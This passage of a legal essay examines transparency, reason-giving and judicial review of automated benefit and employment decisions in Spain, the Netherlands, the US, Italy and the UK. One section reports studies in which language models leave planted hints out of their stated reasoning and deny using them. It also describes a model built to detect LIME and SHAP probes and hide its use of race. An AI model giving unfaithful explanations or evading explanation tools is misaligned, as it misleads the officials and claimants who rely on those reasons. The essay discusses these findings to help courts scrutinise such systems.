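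The government argued that a refused applicant did not need the code because she could prove that she met the published conditions. That is a fair point about a single applicant, but an applicant who saw only a red flag would not know which condition was in dispute, and people who gave up would never reach a court.

The Spanish Supreme Court ruled for the group in September 2025, in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*. It accepted that the state owned the copyright and that releasing code can create security risks, but held that neither automatically outweighs the public's right to information. The court gave weight to BOSCO's effect on the rights of vulnerable people and noted that no independent authority was checking whether such programs worked properly. The judges reasoned that when a program makes the decision, the reasons for it lie in the settings that the designers put into the code.

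Civio brought this as a freedom-of-information case, so it did not have to find a refused applicant or prove that any decision was wrong. This route is useful for checking a whole system, but much less useful to someone who needs help with an electricity bill. The case took about seven years, and Civio reported that at the end of 2025 it still did not have the code.

### Gaming, security and investment

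In SyRI, the Dutch state argued that people could game the system if they knew how it worked. This concern is reasonable for some indicators. Parliamentary papers gave the example of someone who rents several lock-up garages and registers multiple vehicles in a short time. A fraudster who read this could register the vehicles in a cousin's name. But nobody can change their date of birth to lower a score, and the government wants some changes in behaviour. For example, a claimant who learns that officials compare bank records may declare a forgotten account. The objection barely applies to BOSCO, because the conditions for the discount are already public.

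The risk that people will game the system is a reason not to publish a model, but not a reason to withhold it from a judge or an independent expert. An agency could also limit that risk by publishing the factors but not the points or cut-off, or by publishing the model only after retiring it.

The security objection had better evidence in the BOSCO case. The ministry's technical expert warned that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach databases of tax records, disabilities and victims of domestic violence. The lower courts accepted this, and the Supreme Court could not reopen their findings of fact, but it decided that they had given the risk too much weight. The national cryptology centre had advised that releasing code makes the flaws in any program more serious. The court reasoned that if this were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain source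 code from the state.

The judges added that outside scrutiny can help find and fix flaws, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. These points are true in general but do not show that BOSCO was safe to release. A ministry would have a stronger case for delay if it could identify a specific flaw and how long it would take to fix. It could also separate the code that applies the eligibility rules from the code that logs in to databases. The group had offered to accept only the code that makes the decision, which would have given it most of what it wanted at less risk.

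A private vendor has a stronger claim to secrecy than the state. Spain's Tribunal Supremo thought copyright mattered less for BOSCO because the state had created the program for a public purpose and was not competing in a market. A company that sells scoring software does compete, and a rival could copy its code. Conditions on access can reduce that risk. The Spanish judges suggested a ban on sharing the code, a signed promise about its use and a duty of confidentiality. If governments insist on such access when they buy software, some vendors may charge more or refuse to bid. That seems acceptable when the software is used to decide who gets benefits or loses a job, but probably not when it is used to book meeting rooms.

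### What source code leaves out

BOSCO's code is worth reading because programmers wrote the eligibility rules into it. The code for a machine-learned model, however, mostly contains instructions for learning from past cases and applying the result. The numbers produced by that learning, called weights, are usually stored in a separate file.

In a simple example, a program multiplies three facts about a person by three weights, adds up the results and flags anyone who scores above 10. A man has missed 2 appointments, has lived at his address for 1 year and has 3 children. If the weights are 4, -1 and 0, his score is 8 - 1 + 0 = 7 and the program does not flag him. If they are 1, -1 and 4, his score is 2 - 1 + 12 = 13 and the program flags him. The code is identical in both cases, so an expert who saw the code but not the weights could not tell whether the program penalised people for having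 children.

With three weights, the file would settle the question at once. A file of millions would tell an expert little, and other records are often more informative:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| A working copy of the version used | Whether the score was calculated correctly, and how it changes when the expert alters one fact |
| A description of the training data | Whose past cases the model learned from, and whether it learned to predict proven fraud or only past suspicion |
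| Papers on the choice of cut-off | How many wrong flags the agency expected and accepted |
| Test results | How often the model was wrong, and for whom |
| Logs of inputs and outputs | What the software received and returned on the day |
| The history of changes | Whether someone altered the model before or after the decision |

An agency cannot produce records it did not keep, and a court may be unable to reconstruct them. Logs are especially important for language models, which can answer the same question differently on different days.

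## Whether the reasons given are good enough

An agency can disclose its code, test results and logs, and a claimant may still not know why it refused her claim. Reasons are the agency's own explanation of its decision. If the law requires them, a court can set a decision aside because they are missing or inadequate, even if nobody has shown that the result was wrong.

### What reasons are for and when the law requires them

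Reasons let the person affected respond to the decision. A woman who learns that her benefit stopped because the agency thinks she lives with a partner can produce a lease with only her name on it. Reasons also let a court check the decision, since a judge has to know what an official relied on to tell whether any of it was irrelevant. Having to write reasons also disciplines officials, who may find that they can't justify a decision and change their minds. Software weakens this last benefit, because a program that prints an explanation after calculating the result does not then revise the result.

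English law has no general duty to give reasons, as Sales explains. A statute may impose one, and courts usually imply one where a decision resembles a judge's or where fairness demands it. In *Doody*, a case about how long life prisoners must serve, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to show "how his mind is working". In the United States, the due process right to reasons covered most of Houston's teachers, and it also covers people who stand to lose a benefit they already receive.

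De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* compares how eleven legal systems would treat an imaginary tax demand. The demand, generated by a data-mining program, alleges fraud and adds a penalty. The only reason given is the program's result, although the person's income and tax were the same as the year before. Courts in Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and probably the UK would annul the demand for lack of reasons. In Germany and Estonia, the outcome would depend on whether the tax office had evidence. The difference matters to the taxpayer because an agency that loses for lack of reasons can often reissue the demand with a better explanation, while one that loses for lack of evidence has to find evidence first.

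### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho pays for home care for about 3,300 adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each year an assessor visits each person and fills in a form. In the years covered by *K.W. v. Armstrong*, software turned the answers into a budget that capped the person's care. It started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one claimant, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

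In July 2011 the state changed the formula. The starting sum fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, the weights changed, and needing help with mobility no longer counted. Many budgets fell, by as much as 42% according to the complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), whose lawyers helped bring the case. The notices mentioned an assessment and a file review and gave the new figure, but did not explain why it was lower.

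After a court had stopped the cuts, the state proposed a new notice with the whole calculation attached. It argued that people could find the reason for a cut by comparing this year's spreadsheet with last year's. Judge Lynn Winmill of the federal district court in Idaho tried this in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2012), using the spreadsheets of a woman whose budget had fallen by $8,668.41, about a fifth. He could not work out why it had fallen, and her needs did not seem to have changed. He rejected the notice and required a short summary of what had changed, both in the person's circumstances and in the system.

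The state's own worked example shows how little a full calculation can explain. If the calculated budget differed from last year's by more than 25%, the software used a higher or lower figure instead. The notice illustrated this with a person whose calculated budget was $40,800:

| Last year's budget | Calculated budget | Budget assigned | Change from last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $62,000 | $40,800 | $57,600 | -$4,400 |
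| $52,000 | $40,800 | $40,800 | -$11,200 |
| $32,000 | $40,800 | $24,000 | -$8,000 |

In the last row, the formula puts the person's needs $8,800 above last year's budget, but the state cuts the budget by $8,000. Someone could follow every step and still not have been given a sensible reason for the cut.

The state complained about the cost, estimating that explanations would require two more analysts at $131,600 a year, or a new database that might cost millions. A former assessor testified that listing and explaining the changes would take half an hour or less per person. Even by the state's estimate, the two analysts would cost only about $40 per participant, which seems cheap when a cut can be worth thousands.

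In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the order against the cuts. It held that due process requires reasons detailed enough for the person to "prepare a responsive defense". The state had argued that a lower budget took nothing away because people could appeal against it. The judges thought it illogical to use the right to appeal as a ground for denying people the reasons they needed to appeal.

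In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge Winmill of the federal district court in Idaho went further, holding that the state's budget tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. The state started with 3,512 records, but its statistical software could use only 733 of them. State officials estimated that 10% to 15% of participants would get an inadequate budget. When staff still reviewed the tool's figures by hand, they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed, although people with generous budgets presumably had little reason to ask for a review.

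Winmill also rejected a third version of the notice, which let an assessor tick a box to show that she had "observed or verified" a change. If she had relied on someone else's remark, the participant might never learn who had made it or what they had said. Reasons also have to relate to a standard, but on appeal the state would raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the statute nor the state had defined, and it did not explain its refusals. Winmill ordered the state to define the phrase. Because many participants could not read or answer a notice, he also ordered the state to find each of them a committed helper before confirming a cut.

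The two sides settled in 2016, and the state agreed to develop a new system. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, the state has yet to introduce a fair one, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the process.

### Arkansas's care hours

Arkansas used to let nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. From January 2016, an algorithm placed each person in one of 23 tiers based on a 286-question assessment, and nurses could not move anyone between tiers. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Peggy Sanders, who has heart and kidney disease, went from 48 to 21. Louella Jones went from 40 to 19, and testified that she had gone without food and had to stay in soiled clothes. The seven claimants lost 43% of their hours on average. Among all recipients, 47% lost hours and 43% gained them, but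 the claimants argued that the most disabled people had suffered most.

A month before the change, the state wrote to recipients that their programme was getting a new name and promised, "You will continue to receive the same services."

The *Ledgerwood* rulings left open what Arkansas had to tell an individual whose hours it cut. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld a temporary order protecting the claimants because the state's public notice of its new rule had not mentioned the algorithm. In 2018 the trial court barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information* page. The state then adopted a new rule, and the Supreme Court dismissed its appeal as moot, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*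 (2019).

A federal judge, D. P. Marshall, had already dealt with that question in *Jacobs v. Gillespie*. Ledgerwood was at first a claimant in that case but dropped out after winning his administrative appeal. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* (2017), the hearing officer in that appeal and the judge in *Jacobs* both found the state's written explanation inadequate. Marshall ordered the state to explain in plain terms why it was reducing benefits, refer to the relevant parts of the method, and be as specific as reasonably practicable about the person's health. But in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016), he ruled for the state on a separate claim that the system lacked clear standards.

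In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the Eighth Circuit quoted Marshall's order and cited similar rulings from Alaska, North Carolina and Illinois. It let a woman pursue a claim about the notice she received under the system that replaced the algorithm. American courts therefore agree fairly widely that a person whose care has been cut must be told why, but they disagree more about whether the method itself has to be sound.

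Specific reasons can also expose mistakes that nobody suspects. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that lawyers working through the Arkansas program in court discovered that it handled cerebral palsy wrongly. Hundreds of people had received the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Ledgerwood might have found the error without going to court if his notice had listed the conditions the program counted.

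### Italy's rule that an algorithm must be knowable

In judgment 2270 of 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, took much the same position as Winmill. Teachers hired in a national recruitment drive complained that an algorithm had sent them to distant provinces, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. The court ruled for the teachers. It held that an algorithm used in this way must be "knowable", which covers who built it, how it reaches a decision, what it prioritizes and which data it uses. Its formula must come with an explanation that translates it into the legal rule it applies. Nobody could understand how the program had assigned the posts, and that alone made the procedure defective.

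The court repeated the requirement in December, in judgment 8472, and added that the vendor's confidentiality did not excuse a failure to meet it, because a company that supplies such software to a public authority accepts the transparency that comes with public decisions. The judges also required that a human be able to check and correct the result, and that the algorithm not discriminate. According to De Bellis, an Italian law of September 2025 also recognises the duty to give reasons for automated decisions.

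These rulings suit programs like the one that placed the teachers, where someone had written a rule that an agency could translate into a legal rule. It is less clear how an agency could do this with a learned model's millions of weights, and the court did not have to decide that question.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation. The right covers decisions based on the output of a "high-risk" system that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The body using the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

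Unlike the data-protection right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Article 86 also applies when an official makes the final decision. But the explanation it requires may be shallow, since an agency could describe the system's role as "one factor among several" without explaining how the system produced its score. The Act probably does not cover programs that only apply rules written by people, such as Robodebt. De Bellis thinks Article 86 would not cover a tax authority's fraud-detection system either, because of an exception for detecting financial fraud.

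It is unclear when the right starts. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, reports that it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as benefits. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. An agency could reply that nothing counts as high-risk until the rules defining the term apply. Until December 2027, a claimant who has another way to obtain reasons would be wise to use it.

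### One refusal explained three ways

To give reasons, an agency needs to turn a program's output into a statement that a person can answer. Suppose a council's software scores applications for an emergency housing grant and refuses anyone with 50 points or more. It adds 40 points if it treats an applicant's address as unconfirmed, which it does if she has moved in the past six months, has no utility bill in her name, or both. It adds 15 points for a missed appointment. Maria has moved recently, has no bill and missed an appointment, so she scores 55 and the council refuses her.

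The simplest explanation is the rule that produced the decision. The council can tell Maria that it refused her because she reached the limit of 50, with 40 points for an unconfirmed address and 15 for the appointment. This explanation is complete, and she can check it by hand. But the council can give it only because somebody wrote the rules, and a learned model has no written rules to cite.

For learned models, engineers often use feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs. One method removes each fact in turn and measures how far the score falls. Removing either Maria's recent move or her lack of a bill leaves her score at 55, because the other fact still applies. Removing the missed appointment lowers it to 40. By this method, the missed appointment accounts for 15 points and the other two facts for none.

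Another method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score. In three of the six orders, the move comes before the missing bill and adds 40 points, and the bill then adds nothing. In the other three, the bill comes first and adds the 40 points, and the move adds nothing. The move and the bill therefore each get (3 × 40 + 3 × 0) ÷ 6 = 20 points. The appointment gets 15, because it adds 15 in every order.

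| Fact about Maria | Points when taken away alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Moved in the past six months | 0 | 20 |
| No utility bill in her name | 0 | 20 |
| Missed an appointment | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 15 | 55 |

The first method identifies the missed appointment as the only reason, while the second ranks it as the least important. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a council that wanted to seem reasonable could pick whichever result looked better. The results also depend on whom Maria is compared with. Both columns compare her with someone who has none of the three problems. If the council compared her with someone who had also missed an appointment, the appointment would get no points.

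The third kind of explanation is a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would reverse the result. If Maria had kept her appointment, she would have scored 40 and received the grant. Knowing this helps her if she missed it because she was in hospital. But suppose the council has the wrong date for her move and has lost a utility bill she sent. Correcting both errors would reduce her score to 15, and an explanation about the appointment gives her no reason to look for either. Someone also has to decide whether one kept appointment is a smaller change than two corrected records.

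Maria's lawyer could work all this out on paper because there were only three facts. When there are hundreds, engineers usually estimate the attributions, and the estimates vary with the method. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that popular methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Attributions can also hide a model's faults. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues used COMPAS data to build a model that classified people by race. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, feed a model many artificial cases. Their model detected these cases and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations could point to harmless factors instead of race.

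A court should therefore ask an agency which attribution method it used, what it compared the person with, and whether it chose the method before the dispute began. It seems safer to treat an attribution as evidence about the model than as the agency's reasons. Even if the agency had told Maria that it refused her a housing grant because she missed an appointment, missing an appointment would still have to be a lawful ground for refusal.

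### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write an explanation without any of these calculations. Researchers test whether such explanations are true by planting something that changes the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation may still omit what changed the answer.

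The equivalent in a benefits office might be a previous caseworker's note that the claimant "seems evasive". The note could make a model more likely to refuse the claim, and the model could then write a fluent explanation that cites missing payslips and leaves out the note.

Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on twelve models that anyone can download, and found that the rate at which they acknowledged the hints varied from about 40% to 90%. The models mentioned the hints about 87% of the time in their preliminary working, but only about 29% of the time in the final answer. An agency that keeps only the final letter may therefore be discarding the more truthful record. Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable substitute. William Walden reported in 2026 that models denied using hints that experiments showed they had used, even though they were allowed to use them.

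Problems also arise without planted hints, though less often. In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one film came out before another and the reverse. Some models gave the same answer to both questions and defended each answer with plausible arguments. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. All of these studies used quiz-like questions rather than case files, and the models from 2025 are now old, so a court shouldn't apply the percentages to a particular agency's system.

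A court could ask the agency to run the model on the claimant's own file 100 times with the caseworker's note and 100 times without it. If the model recommends refusal in 70 runs with the note and 30 without it, the note affects the recommendation, even if the letter gives payslips as the reason.

### Reasons produced after the challenge

Courts have long distrusted reasons given only after someone has sued. In *Ermakov*, an English case from 1995, a council told a family who had left Greece that it was not satisfied that relatives had harassed them there. After the family challenged the decision, an officer swore that he had assumed the harassment was real but thought they could have stayed anyway. The Court of Appeal refused to let the council replace its reasons. The US Supreme Court has held since *Chenery* in 1943 that courts must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency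 gave at the time. In 2020 it applied the rule to a memorandum, written nine months after the original decision, that gave new reasons for ending a programme protecting young immigrants from deportation.

Sales points out that officials who give reasons after a decision is challenged may shape them to meet the challenge, even when acting in good faith. He thinks this concern applies equally to automated decisions, so an agency that had to give reasons at the time of the decision should not normally be able to change them. But if the agency gave none, English courts have sometimes accepted a later explanation. He suggests that they should be more willing to do so for automated systems, which may be unable to give reasons immediately without losing speed. He still thinks judges should examine such reasons closely, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the output personally.

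The argument that giving reasons would slow decisions down is weak for fixed rules, because a program that can refuse Maria in a second can print the rule just as quickly. The argument is stronger for a learned model, where calculating attributions for every applicant could be slow and most people would never read them.

A better test might be whether the later explanation comes from records made at the time. If the council kept Maria's data and the version of the program that scored her, it can run the program again next year and get the same 55 points for the same reasons. An official cannot reproduce a decision from memory this reliably, so the usual suspicion of late reasons is largely misplaced here. An attribution calculated later from the same model and data is also repeatable, but a judge would need to know that the agency had not tried several methods and submitted the most flattering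 result. A language model's explanation deserves the most suspicion, because the model writes a new one each time it is asked.

### Whether human officials do any better

An agency might object that courts are asking more of software than of people, and there is good evidence that people also rationalise their decisions. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers then secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked people to explain their choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many confidently explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. A housing officer who gives three reasons for a refusal may likewise not know its real cause.

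Courts have never required officials to give reasons that exactly reproduce their thinking, which is a fair objection to any rule that a machine's explanation must exactly reproduce what went on inside it. Courts ask whether the stated reasons are lawful, fit the facts and support the result, and they could ask the same of a letter that a language model drafted and an official adopted.

An official who signs a reason takes some responsibility for it. If the official later treats a similar person differently, a lawyer can quote the reason in that case, and an official who lies about the reason risks their career. Having to defend a reason may also change what the official decides. A model's explanation has these effects only if an official reads it, checks it against the file and is prepared to refuse to sign.

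The comparison also gives courts a reason to demand more of the software. An agency can run the same file through a program a hundred times in an afternoon, with one fact changed. It can't test a housing officer this way, because the officer would remember the file. The agency therefore has less excuse for giving a court an explanation of the program's decision that it has never tested.

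## How far courts defer to the agency

A judge may believe the agency's reasons and still think the decision was wrong. The court then upholds the decision if it was defensible, and each legal system has its own test of what is defensible.

Courts defer to agencies for two main reasons. The legislature gave the decision to the agency, not the courts, and the agency usually knows the subject better than a judge does. The first reason applies whether or not the agency uses software, but the second is weaker when the agency bought the software and cannot explain how it works.

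### Four tests applied to one score

Suppose an agency that licenses childminders uses a learned model to predict who will seriously breach the safety rules, and suspends anyone who scores above 80. When the agency tested the model on old inspection files, 30% of the childminders it flagged had committed a serious breach, compared with 10% of all childminders. But the files came from cities, and a staff memo warned that in rural areas the model did no better than picking names at random. The agency used it there anyway. Ruth, a rural childminder, is suspended after scoring 84, and her suspension letter gives only the score.

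The weakest test is rational basis review, which American courts use under the Constitution when a policy neither burdens a fundamental right nor singles out a group such as a race. The policy survives if it has any debatable connection to a legitimate aim, and the agency doesn't have to prove the connection. A model that finds breaches in cities at three times the ordinary rate has such a connection. Ruth would probably lose, because a court would probably treat the model's failure in rural areas as imprecision, which the test allows.

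The British test of irrationality comes from *Wednesbury* (1948), in which a cinema challenged a ban on admitting children under 15 on Sundays. The Court of Appeal upheld the ban because it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have made the decision. Suspending Ruth for a few days until an inspector can visit is probably within the range of reasonable responses, but ending her livelihood because of the same score probably isn't. English judges also review the reasoning behind a decision. In 2018 the High Court quashed a cut in legal aid fees, partly because the government had relied on a badly flawed statistical analysis. The court treated a serious methodological error as a form of irrationality, and using a model where staff had found it worthless seems to be such an error.

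American courts apply a more searching test, arbitrary-and-capricious review, to federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act. The leading case is *State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court held this arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency also fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect expertise. Ruth would probably win under this test because the agency in her case ignored the memo. That agency could then answer the memo, or stop using the model in rural areas, and decide again.

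Canadian courts focus on the reasons the official gave. They ask whether the reasoning is coherent and fits the facts and the law, and they expect more of it when more is at stake for the person. In *Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto whose parents turned out to be Russian spies. The Supreme Court of Canada held the cancellation unreasonable because the official had not justified her reading of the exception for children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. If an official had to give reasons, a court will not uphold the decision merely because good reasons could have been given. Ruth's letter would fail this test even if she lived in a city, where the model works.

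This ranking is approximate. For instance, English judges review decisions that affect fundamental rights more closely, and can then be stricter than an American judge reviewing a technical regulation.

### Blunt tools in Houston

The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover school districts, so Houston's teachers had to rely on the Constitution and its rational basis test when they argued that their value-added scores were a bad measure of teaching. They alleged that the scores were biased against teachers of certain types and sizes of class, varied widely from year to year, changed with the choice of model or test, and did not match other measures of good teaching.

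The district replied that 42 states used some measure of pupils' performance to evaluate teachers. The teachers' own expert, Rothstein, also conceded that there was good evidence that a teacher's score correlated with her effectiveness, if effectiveness meant her effect on test results. That definition assumes much of what the teachers disputed, but the legal test requires very little of the district.

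The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that three other courts had already rejected similar claims. In *Cook v. Bennett* (2015), Florida teachers complained that the state based their scores on subjects or pupils they did not teach. The federal appeals court thought that the method might be poor but that a rational official could still expect it to improve teaching. In *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), a Tennessee judge gave examples of irrational measures, such as rating Tennessee teachers by test scores in Arizona or by whether the Nashville baseball team had a winning season. In *Trout v. Knox County* (2016), another Tennessee judge called the state's scores a "blunt tool" but said the Constitution did not require a better one.

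Judge Smith followed the earlier rulings in the Houston case. He assumed the teachers' criticisms of the scores were correct but still dismissed the claim, because governments may use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". He did not find that the scores worked, so the district cannot cite his ruling as proof that they did. The teachers did better on their separate claim that they could not check how the scores were calculated.

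Few scoring systems will fail a test that rules out only decisions based on something as arbitrary as a baseball result. A court did find Idaho's care budgets unconstitutional, but the evidence that the state's tool was unreliable was unusually strong.

### The mistake about 68% in Trout

The teachers in *Trout* objected that Tennessee relied on results at a 68% confidence level. The judge answered that 68% must be rational because a civil trial requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, which he equated with 51% confidence.

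These percentages measure different things. A judge who is 51% sure has weighed all the evidence about one claim and finds it slightly more likely than not. A 68% confidence level describes how a method performs over many uses. If a statistician estimates each teacher's effect and draws a band extending one standard error either side of the estimate, about 68% of the bands will contain the true figure. About 32% will miss it, half of them because the estimate was too low. So about 16% of average teachers will appear below average by chance.

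The chance that a low-scoring teacher is really a poor one also depends on how many poor teachers there are. Suppose a district has 1,000 teachers, each either average or poor, and the system flags 80% of the poor ones and 16% of the average ones.

| Poor teachers | Poor teachers flagged | Average teachers flagged | Share of flagged teachers who are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 152 | 21% |
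| 100 | 80 | 144 | 36% |
| 200 | 160 | 128 | 56% |

The system uses the same 68% level in every row, but in the first two rows most of the flagged teachers are average. A judge who knew nothing else about a flagged teacher in those rows could not find it more likely than not that she was a poor teacher. A 51% level would be worse, because the band would extend only about 0.69 standard errors each way and nearly a quarter of average teachers would fall below it.

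Houston's cutoff for an ineffective teacher was stricter, at two standard errors below average. Only about 2.3% of average teachers would fall that low by chance, but the standard error does not account for the bias the teachers alleged.

The outcome in *Trout* may still be right. A policy can be rational even when most of its warnings are false, as with sending fire engines to alarms. But that depends on what follows the warning. Acting on a false warning does little harm if it means observing a lesson, but much more if it means dismissing the teacher. The *Trout* teachers had only missed bonuses, to which they had no protected right.

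### An automated payment rule that failed

In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors*, in which Rose (2020) gave the lead judgment, English claimants persuaded the Court of Appeal that an automated rule was irrational. The rule applied to universal credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. A computer calculated each month's award from the wages a person received during a month-long assessment period. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, was paid on the last day of each month, which was also the first day of her assessment period. If that day fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her employer paid her early, and the computer counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

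This did not even out over time, because parents lost their work allowance, the amount they could earn before their benefit fell, in any period without wages. Suppose someone earns £800 a month and has the 2018 allowance of £192. The government reduces her benefit by 63% of her earnings above the allowance.

| | First period | Second period | Total deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wage in each period | 63% of £608 = £383.04 | 63% of £608 = £383.04 | £766.08 |
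| Two wages, then none | 63% of £1,408 = £887.04 | £0 | £887.04 |

She loses £120.96 although her job and her pay are the same. In 2018 this would have happened four times to someone with Johnson's dates, costing about £484. The monthly swings also did harm. Another claimant, Erin Barrett, received over £900 for some periods and £55 for another, fell behind with her rent and used food banks. A third, Claire Woods, gave up working towards a career in the health service because of when it paid its staff.

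The government argued that a system with millions of claimants needs clear rules and that some people will always fall on the wrong side of them. It also relied on the expense of changing software that had already cost £1.3 billion. Its witnesses estimated that a fix would cost at least about £7.35 million and that correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half.

Rose accepted the general point about clear rules, but the regulations already contained exceptions, including one that shortened an assessment period to ease the government's own administration. Weekends and bank holidays are predictable, and she did not accept that programmers could not make the computer recognise a wage paid a day early. Earlier amendments had been made "without fatally upsetting the computer". She also found very little evidence that ministers had considered the problem when they designed the scheme.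 Leigh Day (2020), the law firm that represented Johnson, quotes her conclusion that the threshold for irrationality is "very high, but it is not insuperable". The other two judges agreed.

Judges rarely reject evidence from officials about what their own software can do. Rose had good reason to, because much of the evidence concerned other problems, such as people paid weekly, or assumed that the only alternative was for staff to calculate everyone's award by hand. Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* describes the double counting as an arbitrary consequence of the system's design. Anyone could demonstrate it with a calendar and some payslips. Ruth lacks the advantage those claimants had, because nobody can find the corresponding fault in a learned model that way.

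The later case of *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021) limits how far *Johnson* goes. A mother worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, which should have exempted her from a cap on benefits. The computer compared her pay in each monthly period with the minimum wage for a month's worth of those hours, about 69. But her employer paid her every four weeks, for 64 hours, so she fell short in 11 periods out of 12. The High Court held this irrational, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, so an absurd result for one group of workers is not always enough to establish irrationality.

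### Whether judges should learn the science

American courts have argued for fifty years about how closely to examine technical decisions. David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, two judges on the federal appeals court in Washington, took opposing positions. In *International Harvester* (1973), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had refused to give carmakers an extra year to meet emission limits. The agency predicted that they could comply, using a formula that adjusted their test results. Leventhal, writing for the court, worked through the formula's assumptions, found them too doubtful and sent the decision back.

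Bazelon agreed with the result but thought judges should not check the formula themselves. He wanted them to require a procedure that would expose its faults, such as letting the carmakers cross-examine the agency's experts. In a 1976 case about lead in petrol, he warned that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable. Leventhal answered that judges are expected by law to acquire whatever technical background they need.

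In Ruth's case, Bazelon would have asked whether the agency had published its test results and let outsiders criticise them. Leventhal would have read the memo and asked why the agency had tested the model only in cities. Bazelon's method became harder to use in 1978, when the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* that judges generally may not make agencies follow procedures that no statute requires. Due process can still require more procedure when someone stands to lose a licence or a benefit. The two methods depend on each other more than Bazelon and Leventhal suggested, since a judge can check an assumption only if some procedure has revealed it.

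Agencies often cite *Baltimore Gas* (1983), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule. The rule told licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. The Court held that courts must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science. But the Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and had offset its optimistic assumption with cautious ones elsewhere. An agency that hid a memo about its model has a much weaker claim to such deference. In *State Farm*, decided 18 days later, the Court ruled against the road safety agency despite its expertise, because it had not applied that expertise to the obvious alternative.

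### Questions of law and questions of fact

For forty years, federal judges also accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive. The Court noted that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires deferential review of agencies' policy choices and findings of fact.

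A programmer who turns a statute into code has to interpret it. Suppose a federal benefit is higher for people who live alone, and the code denies the higher rate whenever records list another adult at the same address. Courts do not defer to the agency on whether having a lodger prevents someone from living alone, which is a question of law, but they do defer on whether a lodger really lives there, which is a question of fact. A claimant is therefore better off if her lawyer can trace an error to the programmer's reading of the statute.

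Technical choices are harder to separate from legal interpretation when an agency uses a learned model. Suppose the law lets an agency suspend childminders who are "a danger to children", and the model predicts who will breach any serious safety rule. The agency has in effect equated being a danger to children with being likely to breach such a rule. It might call this a technical choice about what to measure, but a court could reasonably treat it as an interpretation of the statute.

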